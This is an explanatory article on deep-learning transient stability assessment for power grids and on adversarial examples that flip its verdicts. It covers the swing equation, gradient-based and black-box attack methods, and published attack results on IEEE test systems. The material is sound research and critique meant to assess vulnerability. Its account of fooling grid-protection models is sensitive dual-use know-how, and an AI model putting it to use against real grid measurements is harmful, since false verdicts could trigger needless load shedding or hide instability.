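# Adversarial examples against deep-learning transient stability assessment

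## Transient stability and the models trained to predict it

Transient stability is the ability of a power grid's synchronous generators to stay in step after a severe disturbance, such as a short circuit on a transmission line. Generators that fall out of step usually do so within about a second and can cause a large blackout. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the outcome from the first fraction of a second of measurements, early enough for automatic controls to act. As with other neural networks, a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can reverse the output. On researchers' test grids, such a change can make a network label a collapsing grid as stable. Engineers disagree about how much this matters for a working grid, and the disagreement depends on both how generators behave after a fault and how the networks are trained.

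### Rotor angle and loss of synchronism

In a synchronous generator, a turbine spins a heavy electromagnet, called the rotor, inside a ring of fixed windings. The rotor's magnetic field induces an alternating voltage in the windings at a frequency proportional to the rotor's speed. All the synchronous generators on a 60 Hz grid therefore run at the same electrical speed, the synchronous speed, but their rotors differ in position. The rotor angle, δ, is how far a rotor leads a reference that turns at exactly synchronous speed, measured in electrical degrees. In normal operation, this angle stays constant.

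The angle sets how much power the machine delivers. For one generator that feeds a much larger grid through a line with negligible losses, the electrical output is

Pe = Pmax sin δ

where Pmax depends on the voltages at the two ends and on the reactance (the opposition to alternating current) of the path between them. Output rises with the angle up to 90 degrees and falls beyond it. The machine holds a steady angle when its electrical output equals the mechanical power from the turbine.

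A short circuit close to the generator pulls the local voltage towards zero, and the generator can then send little or no power to the grid. NPTEL's *Chapter 9*, from an Indian university lecture series, puts the turbine's time constant at a few seconds and that of the electrical side at milliseconds. The turbine therefore cannot react in time, and engineers treat its mechanical power as constant throughout. The surplus energy speeds up the rotor, and the rotor angle grows. After five or six cycles, about a tenth of a second at 60 Hz, circuit breakers disconnect the faulted line, which engineers call clearing the fault. Power flows again, and because the rotor angle is now larger than before the fault, the generator delivers more power than the turbine supplies and the rotor begins to slow.

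Whether the generator stays in synchronism depends on how much extra speed its rotor has picked up. If the rotor returns to synchronous speed soon enough, its angle peaks and swings back. Otherwise, the angle passes the point beyond which electrical output again falls below the turbine's power, so the rotor accelerates again and the generator loses synchronism. In the textbook *Stability of Power Systems* (Royal Institute of Technology, Sweden, 2021), Ghandhari explains that a single machine can separate from the rest of the grid in this way, or one group of machines can separate from another while the machines within each group stay synchronized.

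### The swing equation and the equal-area criterion

The rotor's motion follows Newton's second law, which in this setting has the name swing equation. Without a small damping term it reads

(2H/ωs) · d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe

Here ωs is the synchronous speed (377 radians per second at 60 Hz), and Pm and Pe are the mechanical and electrical power, both in per unit (p.u.), meaning divided by a nominal value. H is the inertia constant, the rotor's kinetic energy at synchronous speed divided by the machine's power rating. It is measured in seconds and equals the time for which the stored energy alone could supply rated power. Ghandhari gives 3 to 6 seconds as typical.

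Multiplying the equation by dδ/dt and integrating turns it into an energy balance. With M = 2H/ωs, and ω for the amount by which the rotor exceeds synchronous speed,

½ M ω² = ∫ (Pm − Pe) dδ

The right-hand side of the equation is an area on a plot of power against angle. While the fault lasts, Pm exceeds Pe, and the area between the two curves is the energy the rotor gains. After the fault is cleared, Pe exceeds Pm, and the area is the energy the rotor loses. Under the equal-area criterion, the machine stays in synchronism through its first swing if the rotor can lose all the energy it gained before its angle reaches the value beyond which Pe is again less than Pm.

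As an example, a machine with H = 5 s on a 60 Hz grid has a mechanical power of 1.0 p.u. Its peak electrical power, Pmax, is 2.0 p.u. before the fault, zero during it, and 1.5 p.u. afterwards, because the breakers have removed a line. Before the fault, 2.0 sin δ = 1.0, so the rotor angle δ0 is 30 degrees, or 0.524 radians. After the fault, 1.5 sin δ = 1.0 has two solutions, 41.8 and 138.2 degrees. The smaller is the new resting angle. The larger, δu, is an unstable equilibrium, like a pendulum balanced upside down, and a rotor that swings past it does not return to the resting angle.

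If the breakers clear the fault at an angle δc, the rotor has gained an area of 1.0 × (δc − δ0). The most it can give back is the area under 1.5 sin δ − 1.0 between δc and δu. Setting the two equal and solving gives

cos δc = cos δu + (1.0/1.5)(δu − δ0) = −0.745 + 0.667 × 1.888 = 0.513

and so a critical clearing angle of 59.1 degrees. Substituting that angle back makes both areas 0.508, which confirms the result. The time follows easily, because the net power during this fault is constant and the angle therefore grows with the square of time:

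t = √(2M(δc − δ0)/Pm) = √(2 × 0.0265 × 0.508) = 0.164 s

The critical clearing time is about 0.16 seconds, or ten cycles. Breakers that open after six cycles leave a margin of about 0.06 seconds. The rotor angle has reached only 41 degrees by then, and it peaks at about 80 degrees before swinging back.

At the critical moment the rotor is running only 1.6 percent too fast, and a tiny difference in clearing time can decide whether the machine stays in synchronism. In one of Ghandhari's examples, the critical clearing time is 107.49 milliseconds. A run with the fault cleared at 107.48 milliseconds is stable, while one cleared at 107.5 milliseconds loses synchronism, although the rotor is in almost the same state in both when the breakers open. Any method that predicts the outcome from early measurements has to distinguish between cases like these.

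### How engineers build a learned assessor

The equal-area criterion gives an exact answer for one machine connected to a large grid. No such formula exists for a grid with many generators, each with its own voltage regulator and turbine governor. The reference method for these grids is time-domain simulation, in which a computer solves the grid's equations in small time steps to calculate how it responds to a fault. *Artificial Neural Network For Transient Stability Assessment* (Shahzad, 2022) describes this method as the most common and as highly accurate, but too slow for real-time prediction.

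Simulation time depends on the grid and the software. Peng, Aravena and Sun (2026), in *An Open Machine-Learning–Oriented Dynamic Simulation Dataset for Power System Studies*, attempted about 400,000 simulations of a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses (a bus is a node where lines, generators or loads meet). Each run covered 10 seconds of grid time and took 3.34 minutes on average, twenty times as long as the period it simulated. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, report several to tens of seconds per simulation, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for a neural network. Even several seconds is too long, because the generators would already have separated.

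One older way around this is to simulate in advance. *An Accurate and Fast Start-up Scheme for Power System Real-time Emergency Control* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes schemes in which engineers simulate a list of possible faults, work out a response to each unstable one and store the responses in a table. Looking up a response takes almost no time, but the table has no entry for a fault that was not on the list, and its responses are only as good as the offline simulations behind them. A learned assessor, a model trained to label a disturbance stable or unstable, also relies on offline simulations, but it can classify faults that lie between the simulated ones.

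Building a model to predict transient stability starts with a library of faults, and most studies take theirs from the same small grid, the IEEE 39-bus system. It is a ten-generator model of part of the New England network, apparently as it stood in the 1970s, according to the review by Sarajcev, Kunac and colleagues (2022), *Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Power System Transient Stability Assessment*. One of the ten generators represents the whole neighbouring system. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026) lists the remaining parts as 34 lines, 12 transformers and 19 loads.

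A typical library varies the factors that affect the outcome. *Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment of IEEE 39-Bus System* scales generation and load from 80 to 120 percent of normal in steps of 5 percent, places a three-phase short circuit at seven points along every line, and clears it after 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. *Learning to Test* (2026), which uses this library, reports 12,852 simulated runs, the product of nine load levels, 34 lines, seven fault positions and apparently six clearing times. Other libraries include milder faults. *Power System Transient Stability Assessment Simulations Dataset*, from FESB, the engineering faculty in Split, Croatia, adds short circuits on one or two of the three phases. FESB's *IEEE New England 39-bus test case* condenses 9,360 simulations into 350 numerical features. Single-phase faults are far more common in practice than three-phase ones, so Sarajcev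 and colleagues describe drawing training cases at random, with 70 percent single-phase, 20 percent double-phase and 10 percent three-phase.

Each run then needs a label. The usual yardstick is the transient stability index,

TSI = (360 − d)/(360 + d) × 100

where d is the largest angle, in degrees, that opens up between any two generators during the simulation. If the generators never drift apart the index is near 100. It reaches zero when one rotor has gained a full turn on another, and a negative value means instability.

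The cut-off is a convention that varies between papers. Suprême, de Montigny and Zinflou (2026), in *A Benchmark Graph Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment*, label a case unstable as soon as d passes 180 degrees, when the index is still 33. Peng and colleagues use a different index, 1 − d/180, which reaches zero at 180 degrees. A run in which two rotors drift 200 degrees apart and then recover would count as stable under the 360-degree rule but unstable under the 180-degree rule. In practice, few runs fall between the two thresholds. Suprême and colleagues simulated 20,000 faults on a nine-bus grid with three generators and found none with a separation between 184 and 486 degrees; moving the threshold from 180 to 360 would relabel 30 of them. Their machine model has no damping, so a rotor that slips keeps slipping, and more detailed models may produce more runs in that range. They also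 report that in about 35 percent of their unstable runs, the generators had lost synchronism before the breakers opened. The outcome of these runs is already settled before any post-fault prediction, so including them in a test set may make a model look better than it is.

The last step is to train the network. In the 39-bus library, the input for one fault consists of five signals from each of the ten generators (active power, terminal voltage, excitation current, rotor speed and rotor angle), sampled every 0.01 seconds for 0.6 seconds after clearing, or about 3,000 numbers in total. Other studies use windows of roughly 0.1 to 1 second. The network passes these numbers through several layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and outputs the probability that the grid will go unstable. A training algorithm compares this probability with the label and adjusts the weights to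 reduce the error, over many passes through the library. Older methods such as decision trees needed an engineer to choose informative features first. Deep networks can take the raw time series, as Sarajcev and colleagues point out, which saves work but also makes every sample of every signal an input.

On a real grid, the signals would come from phasor measurement units (PMUs), time-synchronised sensors that report the magnitude and angle of voltages and currents. Yang and colleagues give a reporting interval of 20 to 100 milliseconds. They also warn that classifiers become unreliable when the real grid behaves differently from the training simulations.

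### Assessment before a fault and after one

Studies use "transient stability assessment" for two tasks with very different deadlines. In pre-fault assessment, the model takes the present state of the grid and a hypothetical fault, and estimates whether the generators would stay in synchronism. The model in *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026), for example, combines the pre-fault state with the faulted line, the position of the fault and the clearing time, and labels the case unstable if the estimated probability exceeds 0.5. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* instead uses critical clearing times, and finds each one by repeatedly simulating longer and shorter faults.

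The results guide preventive dispatch. If a plausible fault would destabilise the grid, operators can shift production between generators, or hold back some wind and solar output, until the grid could withstand it. Su and Zhao build a neural network into the optimisation program that plans these changes, replacing the slow simulations. Ghandhari describes the common rule that a grid must be able to withstand the loss of any one important generator or line, and that after such a loss operators must restore this margin, normally within 15 to 20 minutes. That leaves time to check a doubtful answer with a full simulation.

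Post-fault assessment uses measurements taken after a real fault to predict whether the generators are about to separate. An "unstable" prediction can trigger automatic emergency control, such as disconnecting generators or customers, with no time for an operator to review it. Some models forecast the coming swing before classifying it as stable or unstable. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025), for example, forecasts rotor angles and speeds from a limited set of PMU readings to support emergency decisions. An attack on PMU readings just after a fault mainly affects post-fault assessment. Pre-fault models depend more on load forecasts and slower estimates of the grid's state, so a result against one kind of model cannot be assumed to hold for the other without a separate test.

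### Rotor-angle and voltage stability

A fault can also bring down a grid even if its generators stay in step. Short-term voltage stability is the ability of bus voltages to recover within seconds of a disturbance, and *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Hatziargyriou, Milanovic et al., 2020) treats it as a separate category from rotor-angle stability. Short-term voltage instability is typically caused by induction motors, which drive many of the world's pumps, fans and air conditioners. Motors slow down during the fault and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. A motor that has slowed below a critical speed cannot recover when the fault clears, so it stalls and keeps drawing a heavy current. This keeps the voltage low and can stall other motors nearby.

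Transient stability and short-term voltage stability are easy to confuse. Both play out over a few seconds, and Hatziargyriou and colleagues note that generators may lose synchronism as a consequence of voltage instability. For the same reason, *A unified power-grid representation* allows a single unstable event to belong to several classes. The models are also similar. Li, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning based on Transformer architecture for power system short-term voltage stability*, assess voltage stability with the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But the labels for voltage stability record whether voltages recover, while those for transient stability record whether rotors stay in step. Some of the best-documented attacks on learned assessors concern voltage, so they are only indirect evidence about rotor angles.

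### Wrong verdicts and adversarial examples

A learned assessor can label an unstable case stable (a false-stable verdict) or a stable case unstable (a false-unstable verdict). The first error leaves emergency control off when the grid needs it, and the second may trigger it unnecessarily. Sarajcev and colleagues report that engineers generally consider false-stable verdicts more serious. But unnecessary emergency control also does harm. Besides cutting off supply to customers, it can make the grid less stable, as Yang and colleagues warn.

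Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either error because real instability is rare. If 95 percent of test cases are stable, a model that always predicts "stable" will be 95 percent accurate and miss every unstable case. Developers therefore give unstable cases extra weight in training and count the two errors separately. They can also change the probability threshold for reporting instability. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 makes the model miss fewer unstable cases but raise more false alarms. An ordinary trained network has no guarantee against mistaking an unstable case for a stable one. The older direct method, which compares the energy in the rotors with a critical value, can mistake a stable case for an unstable one, but Ghandhari considers it important that the method does not make the opposite error.

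Errors of both kinds occur by accident. An adversarial example produces one deliberately. Let x be the list of measurements that a network f takes as input, and suppose that f(x) is the correct verdict. An adversarial example is an altered list x + η for which

f(x + η) ≠ f(x), with |ηi| ≤ ε for every measurement i

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that an experiment allows to any one input. With a budget of 0.01 p.u., a voltage reading of 0.95 p.u. could be changed to any value from 0.94 to 0.96 p.u. Su and Zhao describe how a perturbed input very close to the true values can still make a model classify an unstable case as stable, so that the necessary controls never start.

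Altering post-fault measurements changes the reported numbers but not how the rotors move, so the correct label stays the same and the network's new answer is an error. The pre-fault case is less clear. Su and Zhao's network takes generator outputs and forecasts of load and renewable production as inputs, and their perturbation budget has to cover forecasting errors as well as tampering. The grid's true state might therefore be anywhere within that budget, and the correct label could be different for some of those states.

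## How a small change in the measurements flips a prediction

A learned assessor splits possible inputs into two regions, stable and unstable. The decision boundary between them is where the estimated probability of instability equals the threshold, usually 0.5. An attack alters the measurements to push a case across this boundary.

### The smallest change that alters the verdict

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the task as a search for the smallest change that alters the model's label:

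minimise ‖η‖ subject to f(x + η) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖η‖ is the size of the change, and the smallest ‖η‖ that flips the prediction is the distance from the case to the model's decision boundary. The new label is an error only if the correct label stays the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore compares the model with a function g that always gives the correct label, and requires g to give the same label before and after the change. For a grid, g gives whether the generators actually stay in synchronism. Experiments use time-domain simulation in place of g.

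*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three ways to measure the size of a change: the number of altered inputs (L0), the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2) and the largest single change (L∞). Changing 3,900 readings by 0.01 p.u. each gives an L∞ size of 0.01 but an L2 size of 0.62, so size limits from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure.

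Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, also give a version that fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise J(x + η, y) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

J is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and y is the correct label. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) point out in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* that the attack is training in reverse. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data to raise the loss, instead of adjusting the weights to lower the loss on fixed data.

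### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model shows why small changes can be enough to flip a prediction. In *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, Song, Tan and colleagues feed their model one second of voltage readings from every bus in the IEEE 39-bus system. At 100 samples per second, that gives 3,900 inputs. Their model assesses short-term voltage stability, but the arithmetic is the same for rotor angles.

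Suppose a model multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and labels the case unstable if this score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each reading by 0.01 p.u. lowers the readings with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 3,900 changes together lower it by 3,900 × 0.0001 = 0.39.

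If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is √3,900 × 0.0001, or about 0.006, which is 62 times smaller than the shift from aligned changes. In an unstable case with a score of 0.1, aligned changes of 0.0026 p.u. per reading bring the score to zero. Random changes of 0.01 p.u. would have to produce a shift 16 times the typical size to do the same, which in practice never happens.

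Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why neural networks are vulnerable. The largest possible shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are too close to linear, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Researchers had previously attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme non-linearity.

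### Methods of finding the change

The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper, applies this idea to a neural network. The gradient ∇xJ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input. The method computes it once and moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇xJ(x, y))

For a linear model such as the one above, no other change within the budget does more damage. For a network, this change only approximates the most damaging one, since the gradient may be different a short distance away. It still works well on images. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4 percent of handwritten digits.

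Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇xJ(x(t), y)) ]

The projection Π moves any reading that has gone outside the budget back to the budget's edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were all similar, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from image networks and does not prove the conjecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the method as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

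DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label, rather than the most damaging change within a size limit. For a linear model, the distance to the boundary is exactly the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. In the example this is 0.1/0.62 = 0.16, or 0.0026 p.u. per reading, as before. For a network, DeepFool replaces the model with a linear approximation, moves the input to that approximation's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report changes about one-fifth the size of those from the fast gradient sign method, but do not guarantee that they are the smallest possible.

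The Carlini-Wagner method combines size and success in a single quantity:

minimise ‖η‖ + c · h(x + η)

The function h is positive until the model gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, and then falls to zero or below. The constant c sets the weight given to success relative to the size of the change, and the method searches for the smallest c that works. This takes far more computation. In one set of experiments, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each. They used the method to test defensive distillation, a training technique that had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent, and their attacks succeeded on every image. A successful attack shows that the boundary is no further away than the change it found. Showing that a model is safe requires a mathematical certificate, because an attack can fail to find a change that exists.

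A universal perturbation is one fixed change, v, that works on most inputs. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) requires that v stay within a size limit and that it change the label of a randomly drawn input with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) demonstrated such changes for image networks. In the linear example, the aligned change lowers the score of every case by the same 0.39, so it can turn unstable verdicts into stable ones but never the reverse. Song and colleagues test two ways of producing universal perturbations for a neural network. One accumulates DeepFool changes over many training cases, and the other trains a second network to generate the perturbation.

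The methods differ in what an attacker must know. A white-box attack computes gradients from the target model. A black-box attack can use a substitute model trained on similar data, because a change that flips one model's prediction often flips another's. Chen and colleagues used a substitute to attack a network that classifies disturbances in voltage waveforms, a different task from stability assessment. Altering 40 percent of the entries in each signal reduced the network's accuracy from 97.5 to 67.5 percent. The table below gives the requirements that Song and colleagues found for their voltage-stability model.

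| Method | Needs the true measurements of the event? | Model needed to compute the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Yes | Target or substitute |
| Projected gradient descent | Yes | Target or substitute |
| DeepFool | Yes | Target |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | Target |
| Universal perturbation | No, but needs training data | Target or substitute |

### Random noise and the worst case

The factor of 62 in the linear example is the square root of the number of inputs, and a similar rule holds for many neural networks. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that to alter the label, a random change must be about √d times as large as the smallest deliberately chosen change, where d is the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the decision boundary does not curve too sharply, and experiments on image networks closely matched the result. *Robustness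 of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) obtained the same scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise. A model can therefore pass a random-noise test even on cases very close to its decision boundary.

Training on noisy data does not solve the problem either. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to the training images, their networks still misclassified 86 to 90 percent of images altered by the fast gradient sign method, about the same as without the noise. Song and colleagues found a similar difference between random and deliberately chosen changes with their voltage-stability model.

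Papers on learned assessors often use "robustness" to mean resistance to random noise. In *Transient Stability Assessment of Power Systems*, Wang, Luo and colleagues train a model on rotor-angle stability and add Gaussian noise of 0.2 to 0.8 percent to its voltage and phase-angle inputs. On the 39-bus system, accuracy falls from 99.62 percent without noise to 98.26 percent with 0.8 percent noise. They also test the model with lines removed from the grid, but not with input changes chosen to mislead it. The result is useful evidence about ordinary sensor noise but little evidence about an attacker, who in the linear example could flip cases 62 times as far from the threshold as random noise of the same size could.

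Accidental errors can be correlated from one sample to the next. For example, a miscalibrated sensor may shift all 100 readings from its bus in the same direction. Suppose that, in the linear example, the weights within each bus share the same sign and each bus has its own random offset of plus or minus 0.01 p.u. The typical shift in the score is then √39 × 0.01, or about 0.06, which is ten times the effect of independent noise but still far below 0.39. A noise test that draws every error independently would not reveal this larger shift.

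### How grid measurements differ from images

Most of these methods come from image recognition, where a person usually must not notice the change. Grid measurements have to pass different checks. Zhang and colleagues point out that pixels have no physical relation to one another, while voltages, currents and power flows must obey circuit laws. A changed voltage at one bus may be inconsistent with its neighbours' readings. Changing only a few inputs by a large amount can work on an image, but in a grid it may push a reading beyond its physical limits.

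The readings also form a time series. The fast gradient sign method moves each reading up or down separately, so a budget of 0.01 p.u. allows the difference between two consecutive readings, taken 0.01 seconds apart, to change by 0.02 p.u. The trace may then be jagged enough that a simple filter could flag it or smooth it out, even though the change to each reading is within the budget.

Control centres already use bad-data detection, which compares measurements with the values that a model of the grid implies. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this check, together with limits on power flows and the requirement that supply match demand, makes security-assessment models harder to fool. But bad-data detection normally accompanies state estimation, which traditionally assumes steady operation. Whether a similar check covers PMU readings in the first fraction of a second after a fault depends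 on how engineers design the system. Testing with attacks that ignore such checks shows only how vulnerable the model is, and may overstate how vulnerable the whole system is.

### When the correct answer changes too

A change in the operating point (the actual generation and load) can change the correct label, whereas a false PMU reading cannot. A model that changes its prediction when the operating point changes may therefore be right.

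In Su and Zhao's pre-fault tests on a 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid, they used projected gradient descent to vary generation and load by up to 5 percent, and the predicted label changed in 63.4 percent of 1,000 cases. Some of the new labels may be correct, because such variations can change whether the grid is stable, and only a new simulation of each altered case could show which labels are wrong. In a separate test, Su and Zhao took an operating plan that was stable in simulation and varied it at random, by up to 20 percent for wind, solar and other inverter-based sources, 8 percent for synchronous generators and 10 percent for loads. The simulated generators lost synchronism in two of several hundred variations. Su and Zhao also report that as the permitted change approaches 10 percent, the range of possible inputs crosses the stability boundary for most of their 1,000 cases.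 The 63.4 percent figure is therefore a fair measure of how often uncertainty of up to 5 percent could undermine a prediction, but it does not measure how often the predictions are wrong.

### Flips near and far from the stability boundary

The model's decision boundary only approximates the grid's actual stability boundary, which separates the disturbances the grid survives from those it does not. In the single-machine example of the previous section, the critical clearing time was about 164 milliseconds. The machine stays in synchronism if the breakers open after 163 milliseconds, when the rotor angle is 58.7 degrees, but loses synchronism if they open after 165 milliseconds, when the angle is 59.4 degrees. An attacker who can change the measured angle by up to half a degree could make it read 59 degrees in both cases.

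Suppose a stable and an unstable case differ by no more than 2ε in every measurement, where ε is the largest change allowed in any one measurement. Either case can then be changed to match the point halfway between them, and no model can classify both correctly from that reading alone. A flip in this region reflects a lack of information in the data and would not by itself show that the model is badly trained. A longer measurement window may separate the two cases, but it would delay the prediction.

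When a fault is cleared after 100 milliseconds, the rotor has reached only 41 degrees, about 18 degrees short of the critical angle. If a half-degree change makes a model classify this case as unstable, the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place, since nearby readings all come from stable cases. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* states the same condition for linear classifiers, which have adversarial examples where a case is further from the true boundary than from the model's boundary.

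The share of flipped predictions is hard to interpret without knowing how close the flipped cases were to the grid's stability boundary. Studies could report this for each case as the gap between the actual and critical clearing times. DeepFool's distance cannot replace that figure, because it measures how far a case is from the model's decision boundary. A flip near the grid's stability boundary is weaker evidence of a defective model, but it can do just as much harm, because generators in a barely unstable case still lose synchronism if emergency control does not act.

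## The case that learned predictors are dangerously easy to fool

Many researchers who study the cybersecurity of power grids consider learned assessors dangerous. A model can label 98 percent of ordinary test cases correctly and still get many of them wrong once someone alters the measurements. Developers who test only on unaltered data would not discover this weakness before putting the model into service. These researchers also warn that a single wrong assessment could lead to a blackout.

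### From a wrong verdict to a blackout

Fooling a predictor is dangerous because operators base decisions on its output. Zhang and colleagues describe how an attack before a fault could make an unstable case look stable, so that operators take no preventive action. The grid may then suffer a cascade, in which each failure overloads other equipment and causes more failures. *Cybersecurity Analysis of Data-Driven Power System Stability Assessment* (2023) also warns that false data could mislead operators into "disastrous decisions" and cause major blackouts.

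After a fault, there is less time to correct a mistake. Song and colleagues write that failing to detect instability can delay or prevent isolating the fault, which may lead to a widespread blackout. According to *Towards Robust Stability Prediction in Smart Grids* (2025), the threat is most severe when demand is high, for example in extreme weather. The grid is then already under stress, and wrongly classifying it as stable could prevent load shedding or keep backup systems from starting.

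*False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that false readings are also harder to notice just after a fault. In normal operation, redundant sensors and error checks would expose an odd reading. During an emergency, genuine readings change abruptly too, so engineers may attribute a false reading to the fault.

Supporters of this view consider the problem real. Zhang and colleagues note that the European iTesla project built a security-assessment toolbox on decision trees, and that engineers validated a similar method on the Entergy grid in New Orleans. They also cite past cyberattacks in Ukraine and Iran as evidence that attackers can get into industrial systems. However, these projects used decision trees to check a grid's security in advance, so they are not evidence that any grid already relies on deep networks to trigger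 emergency control.

### A transient stability model close to a coin toss

Liu and colleagues also attacked a transient stability model, and theirs is one of the few such attacks with detailed published results. They simulated 2,000 three-phase short circuits on the IEEE 39-bus system, with loads from 80 to 120 percent of normal and faults lasting 0.10 to 0.35 seconds. Their model was AlexNet, a network design that became famous for recognising photographs, and its input was the voltage at every bus during the 100 milliseconds after the fault. On clean data, it was about 98 percent accurate at predicting whether the generators would stay in step.

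The attack disturbed the voltages at three of the 39 buses. It was a black-box attack, so it required seeing the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights. A second neural network generated a disturbance for each case in under a millisecond. The model's accuracy fell from 98.75 to 56.00 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Every successful attack changed the model's label from stable to unstable. The experiment therefore produced new false alarms but none of the missed instabilities behind most warnings about blackouts. Suppose, for example, that a model correctly labels 80 cases stable and 20 unstable, and an attack flips 43 of the stable ones. The model now labels 63 cases unstable, 43 of them wrongly, but the 37 cases it still labels stable are all stable. Such an attack could set off emergency control unnecessarily, but it would not hide a real instability.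 Liu and colleagues attribute the one-sided result to their training data, in which a large majority of cases were stable.

It is not clear how many cases these percentages describe. Liu and colleagues mention 50 randomly selected test samples, which could give 56 percent (28 cases) but not 98.75 percent, because 98.75 percent of 50 is not a whole number. Both percentages would fit a test set of 400 cases, one-fifth of the 2,000 simulations, with 395 correct predictions before the attack and 224 after it. If the lower figure does come from only 50 cases, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 70 percent. Accuracy fell a long way in either case, but exactly how far is uncertain.

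The paper also gives a success rate of 43.29 percent, which appears to be the relative fall in accuracy:

(98.75 − 56.00)/98.75 = 0.4329

On that reading, the attack overturned 43 percent of the originally correct verdicts. Liu and colleagues compare this with 70.67 percent for an earlier black-box attack, which their group presented in *A GAN-Based Data Injection Attack Method on Data-Driven Strategies in Power Systems* (2022) and also tested on transient stability. They accept the lower rate because the newer attack needs less access to protected parts of the grid.

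Most attacks on measurements leave the grid untouched, but this one also slightly disturbs the actual voltages, so the correct label could change along with the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues confirmed by simulation that the grid remained stable in the one example they describe in detail, so the model's new prediction was wrong. Running the same check on every case where the prediction flipped would show how many of the others were also errors.

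The model received voltage readings more often than PMUs normally supply them. It received one every 0.4 milliseconds, or 250 per bus in the 100-millisecond window. Yang and colleagues give PMU reporting intervals of 20 to 100 milliseconds, which would yield at most about five readings per bus in the same window. The three disturbed buses therefore contributed 750 inputs, compared with at most about 15 at PMU rates. In the linear example of the previous section, the damage from small aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs the attacker controls. Fooling a model that uses ordinary PMU reports might therefore require a larger disturbance at each bus, but only a separate test could establish this.

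### Other networks and larger grids

Liu and colleagues then tested the disturbances they had generated against AlexNet on VGG16, SqueezeNet, ResNet18 and InceptionV3. Accuracy fell significantly on these networks too, which supports the claim that an attacker does not need to know the target's design. ResNet18 and InceptionV3 lost less accuracy than AlexNet and VGG16.

The researchers attribute that difference to the additional layers and more precise decision boundaries of ResNet18 and InceptionV3. Another explanation is that these two networks are less similar to AlexNet. VGG16 is essentially a deeper version of AlexNet, so a disturbance that works on one should also work on the other. The researchers would have to generate new disturbances against each of the more complex networks to find out whether they are harder to fool. All five networks were also designed for image recognition,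 and the results may not carry over to recurrent networks or Transformers, which process measurements as a sequence.

The group repeated the AlexNet test on IEEE systems with 57, 118 and 145 buses, using 2,000 simulated cases for each. The attack reduced accuracy on all three, especially the 118-bus and 145-bus systems. On larger grids, the attacker had to control more power sources to keep the success rate high.

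### False-stable verdicts from accurate models

The main finding of *Vulnerability of data-driven transient stability prediction to cyber-physical attacks* (Aygul, Mohammadpourfard and Genc, 2026) is false-stable verdicts, which were missing from Liu and colleagues' results. Aygul and colleagues tested 18 model designs, including recurrent networks, convolutional networks and decision-tree ensembles, on the 39-bus system and the WECC 179-bus system, a simplified model of the grid in western North America.

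One simple attack scaled measurements up by a uniform factor, which caused models that depended on the size of their inputs to label unstable cases as stable. A decision tree, for example, compares each input with fixed thresholds, and an inflated reading can cross one. If a model has learned to associate low voltage with instability, a reading of 0.80 p.u. would be a warning sign, but a 15 percent increase raises it to 0.92 p.u., which looks much healthier.

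To find out why the models failed, Aygul and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. Under attack, the inflated inputs dominated the prediction, outweighing the physical signs of instability. The researchers call these inputs "counterfeit signals of stability".

They also describe a "Top-Tier Trap", in which some models that performed very well on clean data deteriorated substantially on the larger grid. Tests on a small system can therefore overstate how robust a model is, which is a serious problem for the field because so many studies use only the 39-bus system. An engineer who picks the model with the best clean accuracy may also end up with one that fails badly under attack.

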